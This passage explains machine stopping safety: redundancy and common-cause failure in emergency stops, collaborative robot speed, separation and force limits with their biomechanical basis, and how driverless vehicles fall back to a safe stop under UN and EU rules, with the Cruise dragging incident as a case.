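This is 170 times better than one channel, and cuts the time out of order to 13 minutes a year. (Squaring the single-channel result would give a 4 under the line, which is too optimistic, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same moment, just before the test.)

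The technician has to test each channel separately. If one contactor has welded shut, the other still stops the lathe when someone presses the button, so a test that checks only whether the lathe stops will miss the fault. The lathe then starts the next year with one working channel instead of two.

### Why shared causes set the limit

The two channels are never fully independent. They may share a cabinet that overheats, a power supply that surges, or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call one event that disables several channels a common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's dangerous failures also disable the other. The probability of failure on demand is then

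((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 5%, the first term is 2.3×10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.2×10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.4×10⁻⁴. Shared causes account for one in twenty failures in each channel, but nine-tenths of the probability that the stop fails. The table shows other cases with the same failure rate and a yearly test.

| Channels, any of which can stop the machine | Share of failures with a common cause | Probability of failure on demand | Time out of order per year |
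|---|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | 4.4×10⁻³ | 38 hours |
| Two | 0% | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 13 minutes |
| Two | 2% | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 1 hour |
| Two | 5% | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 2.1 hours |
| Two | 10% | 4.6×10⁻⁴ | 4 hours |
| Three | 5% | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 1.9 hours |

A third channel adds little here. It nearly eliminates the first term, which was already small, and leaves the second unchanged. Separating the channels better, so that β falls from 5% to 2%, helps far more. Testing every month also helps far more, bringing the two-channel figure down to about 1.8×10⁻⁵, provided the test can reveal the shared fault. A test on a cool morning may miss a relay that sticks in the afternoon heat.

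Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish shocks, which disable the channels at the same moment, from stresses such as heat, damp or vibration, which wear them out over time. When a stress is the cause, one channel will often fail before the other, so the safety relay may have time to detect the first fault, but a shock leaves no time for this.

Designers rarely know β precisely. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates values for the Norwegian petroleum industry from operating experience. Machine builders usually rely on a checklist in ISO 13849-1, which gives up to 100 points for eight measures. Protection against dirt and electromagnetic interference earns 25, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, and physically separating their signal paths earns 15. Circuits in categories 2, 3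 and 4 need at least 65 points, which the standard's calculations treat as a β of 2%.

Hauke and colleagues write that a β of 10% removes almost all the benefit of a second channel. The calculations above show a smaller loss, since at 10% the pair still fails nearly ten times less often than a single channel. But it fails 18 times more often than a designer who assumed the channels were independent would expect.

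### Two channels on one chip

Vehicle makers increasingly want to run safety functions on the same powerful chips as the rest of the vehicle's software, which makes it harder to keep channels independent. Wen and Tan's emergency stop, meant for driverless vehicles in places such as ports and mines, puts both channels on one chip. One runs on a processor built into the chip, the other on a processor made from its programmable circuitry. They differ in design, memory and program code, so the same bug is less likely to affect both. Each channel reads the button separately and compares its result with the other's.

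The design coped well with faults in a single channel. When Wen and Tan disconnected an input or made one channel report itself unhealthy, the other channel detected the disagreement and entered its fault state. However, many of the faults they introduced by software command only set the fault flag, so those tests showed how the design reacts to a fault, not whether it can detect one. They did not inject physical faults inside the chip or run environmental tests.

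Comparing the channels cannot reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, because they will still agree. Wen and Tan acknowledge this and give the example of a disturbance in the shared power supply. They calculate a mean time to dangerous failure of 1,863 years for the programmable side and 116,962 years for the other, of which the standard lets them count only 100. These figures are based on random failures in each channel's circuits and do not account for a surge that reaches both.

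The prototype scores 80 points on the checklist, where the minimum is 65. Wen and Tan count 25 of those points for protection against electromagnetic interference, based on measures that were planned for the finished vehicle and not tested on the prototype. The standard gives no partial credit for a measure, so without those 25 points the prototype scores 55 and falls below the minimum. The 15 points for separation are also debatable because the two channels are on the same piece of silicon.

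The second channel's watchdog has a similar problem. It is software running on the processor it monitors, so a fault that stops the processor from responding to its timer also stops the watchdog. Wen and Tan say a production version would need an independent hardware watchdog.

The prototype's outputs also only light indicator lamps. They do not yet cut power to a motor, which is the hardest part of the path. When a channel detects a fault in itself, it switches off both its stop request and a separate signal that shows it is healthy. The eventual motor controller will therefore have to treat a missing health signal as a command to stop. If it responded only to stop requests, a vehicle with a faulty channel could drive on. Wen and Tan claim PL d for the design, which is a reasonable target, but the evidence does not yet establish independence.

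### What the calculations assume

All these figures depend on knowing how parts fail. Engineers have lists of how switches, valves and wires fail, and of which faults they may exclude from their analysis. The part of ISO's standard that governs these exclusions dates from 2012, and ISO is revising it. But the lists of component faults don't cover design mistakes, such as specifying the wrong part or forgetting that the machine will stand in a salty wind. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure probabilities are worthless if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. Most software faults are design mistakes too, because every copy of a program has the same bug from the first day.

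The calculations also need failure rates that match real use. These rates come from manufacturers and from databases of parts in service, which often do not separate dangerous failures from safe ones. Designers then assume that half are dangerous. They also treat the rate as constant, although contacts and valves wear out. These approximations work tolerably well for parts that thousands of machines have used for years, but a new part may have no failure record.

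Finally, the calculations assume that faults are not deliberate. A contact is no more likely to weld when someone's life depends on it, and when one channel fails by chance, nothing deliberately disables the other. But a worker who wants to keep a machine running can bridge both channels in a minute, and failure rates for contacts and relays don't give the probability that someone will do so.

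## How do robots stop when they share space with people?

In the robot cell described earlier, the light curtain stands about a metre from the danger, so the arm has stopped by the time anyone reaches it. Many factories now want a robot to hold a part while a worker drives in the screws, so they can't keep that distance. An arm moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s² travels 0.1 m before braking and about 0.125 m while braking. If the worker's hand is 20 cm in front of it, the arm hits the hand even if a sensor detects the danger immediately. Waiting for someone to press the red button would take even longer.

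ISO's 2025 robot standard requires automatic protective stops to be more reliable than emergency stops. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop needs performance level (PL) d by default, and an emergency stop needs only PL c.

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for what people then called collaborative robots. It gave designers four options, listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The robot can stand still while a person is close, move only when the person guides it by hand, keep its distance, or move gently enough that a collision does no harm.

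### Standing still with the power on

In a monitored standstill, the arm stops before a person comes close, and its motors stay on to hold it in place. This is a category 2 stop, so a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. A worker can put a part in the gripper and step back, and the robot carries on without a manual reset. Holding the arm with the motors also reduces wear on the brakes, which would otherwise clamp hundreds of times a day.

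According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 standard treats this as a general safety function. IBF Solutions therefore counts only the other three options as types of collaboration.

### A switch with three positions

In hand guiding, the worker steers the arm by a handle, for example to place a heavy windscreen in a car. The handle has an enabling device, a switch that the worker must hold in its middle position for the robot to move. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing the switch all the way, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it. After a full squeeze, the worker has to release the switch completely before it will work again. Otherwise, the switch would pass back through its middle position as the worker relaxed their grip, and the arm would restart.

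An enabling device applies the de-energise-to-trip principle to a person. It stops the robot if the person holding it faints, stumbles or drops the handle, whereas an emergency stop needs someone to act. The device triggers a protective stop, with performance level d (PL d) as the default.

The teach pendants that technicians use inside the robot's fence have the same switch. In manual mode the arm normally moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new standard allows a faster manual mode, but only for checking programs and only with a three-position device. The switch mainly protects the person holding it, and anyone else who leans into the arm's path depends on that person noticing.

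### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, laser scanners or cameras track how far people are from the robot, and the robot slows down or stops before they can reach it. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that still leaves time to stop. It has six terms:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

The table shows the calculation for the arm used earlier, which takes 0.6 s to stop from 2 m/s and 0.225 s from 0.5 m/s.

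| Term | What it covers | Arm at 2 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's approach at 1.6 m/s until the arm has stopped | 0.96 m | 0.36 m |
| Sᵣ | The arm's travel during its reaction time | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | The arm's travel while braking | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Zₚ | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
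| Zᵣ | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S | Total | 1.90 m | 0.68 m |

The two position errors are assumed values. The intrusion depth comes from a rule for light curtains, C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects, here 30 mm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this rule and a faster approach speed of 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. It also warns that a walking robot can itself approach the curtain, and that the robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance.

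The total at 2 m/s is nearly twice the distance of the light curtain in the fenced cell. Designers measure the curtain's distance from the furthest point the arm can reach, so the arm's travel is already included. Here they measure from the arm's current position, so they have to add its travel because it may be moving towards the person.

Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s cuts the required distance by almost two-thirds, mainly because the person has less time to walk. Many systems therefore slow the arm in steps as someone approaches. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a required distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop, so 0.85 m was needed just to allow for the person's approach.

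*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a much shorter distance of 0.236 m, before adding intrusion depth and the error in the person's position, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 s. This seems too short because it allows only 5 cm for braking. Steady braking from 5 m/s in 0.1 s would take 25 cm, which brings the total to about 0.44 m.

Even 0.68 m is too far away for someone to take a part from the gripper, so the robot must either stand still or be safe to touch while it moves.

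### Making the robot tolerable to touch

Designers who use power and force limiting accept that the arm will sometimes hit someone, so they limit how hard it hits. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective masses of the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H, and the spring is the body tissue, with stiffness k.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from this model. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment, and the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μv². Here v is their relative speed at first contact, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses:

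μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A spring compressed with force F holds F²/(2k) of energy. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the highest force allowed on that body part, gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F/√(μk)

This formula doesn't include reaction time or braking distance, so if the arm stays below this speed, the first blow stays within the limit even if the arm has not begun to stop. A fence or scanner protects people only if the robot stops before they reach it. Power and force limiting makes the robot slow, light and rounded enough to touch people safely, so their safety depends less on the robot stopping in time.

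The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 12 kg. For the body, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's values, which include a force limit of 140 N for both the hand and the chest. That limit applies to lasting contact. For blows shorter than half a second it doubles to 280 N, except on the skull, forehead and face, where it stays the same. For the hand, the reduced mass is

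μ = (12 × 0.6)/12.6 ≈ 0.57 kg

and the speed limit is

v = 280/√(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

The table gives the results for three body parts, first when they can recoil and then when something clamps them in place.

| Body part | Stiffness | Effective mass | Force limit, free to recoil | Speed limit, free to recoil | Force limit, clamped | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |
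| Chest | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 140 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Face | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 65 N | 0.07 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 N. But it also receives more of the energy in a collision, because the trunk hardly moves when hit, while the hand is light and gets knocked aside.

If the arm pins the hand against a fixed surface, the hand can't recoil. Its effective mass is then infinite, μ equals the robot's full 12 kg, and the speed limit falls to a ninth of the limit for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the body part's ordinary mass in the formula, as if it could still move. For the hand in this example, that would allow 0.68 m/s, more than four times the speed listed in the table. This gap is serious because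 people put their hands between robots and fixed surfaces.

Low speed alone does not make contact safe either. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the standard's final draft, in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. In the paper's example, contact at that speed is safe for a hand that can recoil, but not for a clamped hand or a face.

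A designer who cannot tell which body part the robot might hit has to set its speed for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a light research arm's speed limit for striking a chest could average 1.55 m/s if the person can recoil and the controller has the arm's effective mass in each posture. The limit drops to 0.10 m/s if the controller has to use the limit for a clamped face and the specification's rougher estimate of mass. *A General Safety Framework* describes a compromise in which the robot moves fast and keeps its distance while people are far away, then switches to limiting its force when they come close.

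### Stopping after contact

The robot still has to stop, because the higher force limit applies for only half a second. After that, the force on a hand must be below 140 N, and a motor that keeps pushing could exceed this no matter how gently the arm first touched the hand. The controller therefore has to detect the contact and react. Early designs estimated the force from changes in motor current and stopped the arm when the estimate rose.

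A robot arm that stops and locks its brakes may keep a person's hand trapped. To free the hand, the arm has to relax, back away or let the person push it off, just as a pair of rollers has to open after an emergency stop to release someone caught between them.

When a robot shares space with people, the most important safeguard is its speed limit, whereas in a fenced cell it is the stop triggered by opening the door. A controller fault that doubles the arm's speed also doubles the force of the blow, so a safety function monitors the speed and triggers a protective stop if the arm exceeds the limit.

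### Where the limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 does not allow unintended contact to go beyond the onset of pain, so researchers had to measure when contact starts to hurt. The main study, at the University of Mainz, ended in 2014. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes its aim as mapping the thresholds at 29 points on the body. The researchers held each of 100 healthy adults in a rigid test frame and slowly pressed a metal block, 14 mm square, against each point until it began to hurt. A film on the block recorded the peak pressure.

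These tests provided the pressure limits for clamping with fairly sharp parts. Most of the other limits, including those for impacts, came from existing literature. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) reports that most were provisional because the committee lacked a complete set of reliable data.

The institute's researchers set out to replace them. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. To test clamping, they pressed a block or a foam pad against the skin until the volunteer pressed a switch. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer called out that it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they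 would not tense their muscles before the blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the limit there is an estimate.

The table compares the resulting limits for blunt contact with those in the specification.

| Body part | Impact, ISO/TS 15066 | Impact, Behrens and colleagues | Clamping, ISO/TS 15066 | Clamping, Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N | 140 N | 150 N |
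| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N | 140 N | 80 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 90 N | 110 N | 60 N |
| Forehead | 130 N | 150 N | 130 N | 110 N |

The values agree well for the hand but not for the trunk. With 110 N as the limit for the chest, the 12 kg robot could move at only 0.23 m/s instead of 0.58. On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in clamping, which is close to the specification's factor of two. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so a factor of two allows too much impact force in some places.

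Contact within the new limits can still hurt. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds to match the specification's pressure limits, so about three-quarters of people would feel pain before the force reached the limit.

They also dispute the Mainz measurements. They repeated the Mainz method on 11 people and found that the pressures the Mainz researchers had reported were on average nearly three times higher than their own. For the abdomen, the Mainz researchers reported 335 N/cm² and they found 49 N/cm². Over even one square centimetre, 335 N/cm² implies a force of about 335 N, but the Mainz researchers reported a force of only 36 N there. This is a strong objection because soft tissue spreads a load and should not produce such a peak.

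However, Behrens and colleagues tested only eleven people, and they had to estimate the pressure at the block's edges, which the film did not cover. Their results agree better with those in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), which tested 90 Korean men at 15 points. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 adults, found considerable differences between studies and attributed them to different contact conditions.

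A blow can hurt without causing injury, which works in the specification's favour. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. On that estimate, a 280 N blow to the breastbone would hurt most people but probably not bruise them. They ask whether a limit based on pain is too strict, since it makes robots slow. But only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in several people, so the factor of three is a weak basis for allowing harder blows.

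### What collision tests and accident records show

Before anyone works beside the robot, the company that sets it up in the workplace, called the integrator, has to measure the force and pressure of its collisions. The robot strikes a device fitted with sensors, whose spring and padding are chosen to match the stiffness of a human body part.

Real robots can have much lower speed limits than the 1.35 m/s calculated for a free hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the specification's formula to robots striking the back of the hand. With a force limit of 280 N, the formula allows 0.26 m/s for the Universal Robots UR10e and 0.32 m/s for the KUKA iiwa. Given the specification's stiffness for the hand, the formula produces speeds this low only if the hand cannot recoil.

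Measurements like these can show that a robot meets the limits, but not that the limits prevent injuries. The volunteer tests are some evidence that they do, since none of the 112 people in the Fraunhofer study suffered even slight skin damage. Accident records would be better evidence, but DGUV's count of serious robot accidents ends in 2012, four years before ISO published the specification. It also covers all industrial robots, most of which worked behind fences.

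### Why the application is collaborative and not the robot

The contact model explains one of the main changes in the 2025 standard, which drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead. An arm with rounded edges may be harmless until someone fits it with a screwdriver. Where pressure sets the limit, Zanella and colleagues calculate that halving the contact area halves the permissible speed. Safety also depends on the load, any table where a hand might get trapped and the height of a worker's face. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe these robots are safe by design may neglect the other precautions.

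The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the application and the finished cell, and now includes most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation formula became binding, while the force and pressure limits moved into an annex for guidance. The values of those limits did not change, even though Behrens and colleagues had published lower ones for the trunk three years earlier.

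Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the finished cell does not need a fence if scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people. Nelson Shea led the ISO working group and works for Universal Robots, which sells robots for such cells.

Part 1 also requires more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required only a few. One new function limits stopping distance by keeping the arm slow enough to stop within a set distance. The cell's designer can then use that distance in the separation formula. For robots without functions that limit stopping time or distance, the manufacturer has to measure stops at 33, 66 and 100% of full speed, load and reach.

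The standard divides robots into two classes. Class I robots weigh at most 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N and move no faster than 0.25 m/s. Their safety functions generally need only PL b. All other robots are Class II and generally need PL d, which the old standard required of every robot. The 50 N limit is lower than every force limit in ISO/TS 15066, including the 65 N for the face, but Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of only 40 N for clamping the jaw muscle.

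The cybersecurity requirements are also new. Manufacturers and integrators have to assess the threats and, where they find a safety risk, add protection such as user authentication or encryption. Safety settings also need a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that reveals any change. These protections matter more when a robot has no fence, because the safeguard may be a speed limit stored in software, which someone could defeat by changing 0.2 m/s to 2 m/s.

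The European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, IBF Solutions reports, under the outgoing machinery directive.

All this makes collaborative work expensive to set up and to change. Hartmann and colleagues expect engineering costs to rise even for simple applications, and think fences or separation monitoring will often remain the better choice where the robot has to move fast. Integrators cannot settle the final speeds until the cell is almost finished, because they have to measure the collisions first. Behrens told The Robot Report that a factory has to verify the application again if it changes the robot's program.

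## How does a driverless vehicle stop?

A car that loses power on a motorway keeps rolling among other cars, whereas a robot arm that loses power stays inside its fence. If air resistance and tyre friction slow the car from 130 km/h by an average of 0.3 m/s², it coasts for two minutes and covers 2.2 km, and the road will probably bend before then. Braking as hard as possible would stop the car much sooner, but in a fast lane. A driver who comes round a bend at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 160 m to stop behind it.

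A driverless vehicle's driving system therefore has to keep running until the vehicle has stopped. This resembles a category 1 stop, except that the system also has to steer, monitor traffic and find somewhere to stop.

### What counts as minimal risk?

The vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE that also defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3 the system drives, but a person has to take over when the system signals. At level 4 the system has to handle its own failures within the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it has to do so everywhere.

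According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as one to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. J3016 calls the driving that leads to this condition "fallback", while regulators usually call it a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines the manoeuvre as one aimed at stopping the vehicle safely, and the condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash.

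Under J3016, the minimal risk condition can vary with the failure and the surroundings, so it is unclear whether a car stopped in a traffic lane has reached it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that the term mixes up two ideas: the best stop the driving system can manage in its present state, and the stop people should expect from a working system in that vehicle on that road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both are a stop in the lane, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do, but it is a failure because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

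If "minimal risk" meant the best a system could manage, every system would always achieve it. A level 3 car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would count as level 4. This argument is convincing, although the Center concedes that the driving system is hard to distinguish from the rest of the vehicle. The part that applies the brakes could belong to either.

### From fault to standstill

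The system first has to detect that the trip cannot go on. A part may have failed, or the vehicle may have reached the limits of its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Heavy snow might start to fall, for instance, or the lane markings might disappear.

Next the vehicle has to choose where to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers parking outside the traffic lanes to a controlled stop in the vehicle's path. But parking takes time and needs working steering, brakes, propulsion and sensors. A car that has lost its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic may drain its reserve before it reaches the roadside. A flooded road, a broken axle or contradictory sensor readings can also force a car to stop in its lane. In 2019 the Consortium asked standards bodies to specify when a vehicle should give up trying to park and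 stop where it is. This may be the hardest decision in the sequence, because every extra second of driving on damaged equipment adds risk.

The vehicle then has to carry out the manoeuvre with the parts that still work, so designers fit spare brakes and steering. The Consortium wants vehicles to always keep enough power in reserve to brake from their top speed. If the driving system has failed, a simpler part of the vehicle may have to brake in the lane. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count the result as a minimal risk condition, but it is still better than letting the vehicle coast until it crashes.

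Hazard lights warn the traffic behind. Once the vehicle has stopped, something that does not depend on power, such as a parking brake, must hold it in place. A driver, remote staff, a recovery crew or the police then have to take charge of it.

### A worked case on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a person sits behind the wheel. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations, and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes to reach a stopping place.

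The car signals the driver to take over when, for example, it detects a fault, or the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The table is for a car that stays in its lane and holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A light and a sound or vibration alert the driver, and any film on the car's screens stops | 0 m |
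| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is at a standstill | 524 m |

The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for. From 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, it stops in

t = v/a = 36.1/4 ≈ 9 s

and covers

d = v²/(2a) = 36.1²/8 ≈ 163 m.

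At 60 km/h the whole sequence takes about 14 s and 200 m. When a handover is expected, for instance before a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h that means at least 524 m before, unless the car slows down while waiting for a response.

Limiting how hard a vehicle brakes protects the people behind it. Suppose a following driver at the same speed reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of about 14 m if the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², and about 81 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². The regulation allows harder braking after a severe failure, or very briefly to rouse the driver with a jolt. Braking at more than 5 m/s² to avoid a collision counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which has its own rules.

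The car must aim for the stopping place with the lowest risk it can achieve in the circumstances, including its own failures. This wording sets a lower standard for a poorly equipped car, a weakness the Stanford Center for Internet and Society also found in J3016. The rules for changing lanes are more exact. The car normally has to wait three seconds after the stopping manoeuvre starts before it changes lanes, and it switches from hazard lights to indicators while it moves across. It may make an approaching driver brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change.

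The car can skip the ten-second wait if a failure is severe. Otherwise, the wait gives the driver time to look up and understand the situation, though someone absorbed in a film may need longer. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, even a paid safety driver was not watching the road. If a driver does not respond, the car has to stop on its own.

After the manoeuvre, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, the car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been switched off and on again. This works like the latch on an emergency stop button. If an emergency manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill, however, the system keeps operating and the regulation allows it to drive off by itself.

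### The 2026 rules

Regulation 157 assumes a driver whom the vehicle can ask to take over. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for vehicles that may not have a driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are two closely matched texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no legal force until a country writes it into national law, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says the United States almost certainly won't.

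Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect around 30 January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person. After it goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

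The rules set out when a vehicle must fall back to a safe stop, but not how or where it should stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under draft guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. The guidance will not be binding, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027.

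The new texts also rename the goal a "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs records, the drafters replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" in their tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A likely reason is that nobody can verify that a car stranded in a lane poses the lowest possible risk, as "minimal" implies. "Mitigated" is a more honest but less demanding standard, since it implies only that the risk is lower than if the car had carried on.

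This matters in practice because the reporting rules have a gap. Manufacturers have to report a vehicle that needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from April, points out that they don't have to report one that reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. They also don't have to report conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A car that parks just beyond the brow of a hill therefore doesn't count as a failure. If another car hits it, the collision should be reportable in its own right, but regulators may never hear of the near misses that came first.

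In July 2026 the drafters removed text about the stopping place from the draft guidance and postponed the question of what to do when that place may have contributed to a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada has since proposed requiring the vehicle to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it. Britain has listed further open questions, including how to define the condition and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. A new working group meets for the first time on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

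### When is a stop complete?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but struck her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

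Cruise said in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, that the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera on the car's left side had captured the woman's legs, but the system did not classify or track them as a person. The system still had not recognised that she was there when a rear wheel slipping against her caused the car to stop a second time.

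Pulling over is normally the better choice, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's preference for parking reflects this. But a ranking of stopping places works only if the path to the better place is clear, and after a collision someone may be lying under the car. Staying at the first stop was the safest option available, but the software treated that stop as a step toward a better one. Factory standards avoid this by requiring a stopped machine to stay stopped until a person has dealt with the cause.

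Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests are unlikely to reveal an error that rare, so engineers would have had to find it by asking in advance what could be under a car that has just hit someone. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars within weeks of the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports.

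Under the new UN Regulation 185, a driverless vehicle's driving system must be checked after a crash before the vehicle moves on, unless it has to move sooner, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. That check would not have been enough in San Francisco if it covered only the system's own condition, because the Cruise car could still steer, brake and accelerate but had misidentified what had happened.

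The European Commission's regulation lets a remote operator ask the vehicle to start a minimal risk manoeuvre and, once it has stopped, to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive it, and the vehicle's own system continues to steer and watch for obstacles. The speed limit alone would have done little to protect the woman under the Cruise car, because at 6 km/h a car covers 6 m in less than four seconds. The benefit comes from having a person look at the camera images before the car moves, provided that the cameras show the right place and the person is free to look.

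### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across whole districts. Waymo, Google's sister company, was running hundreds of driverless taxis there. Many stopped at dark junctions, some for several minutes, and added to traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

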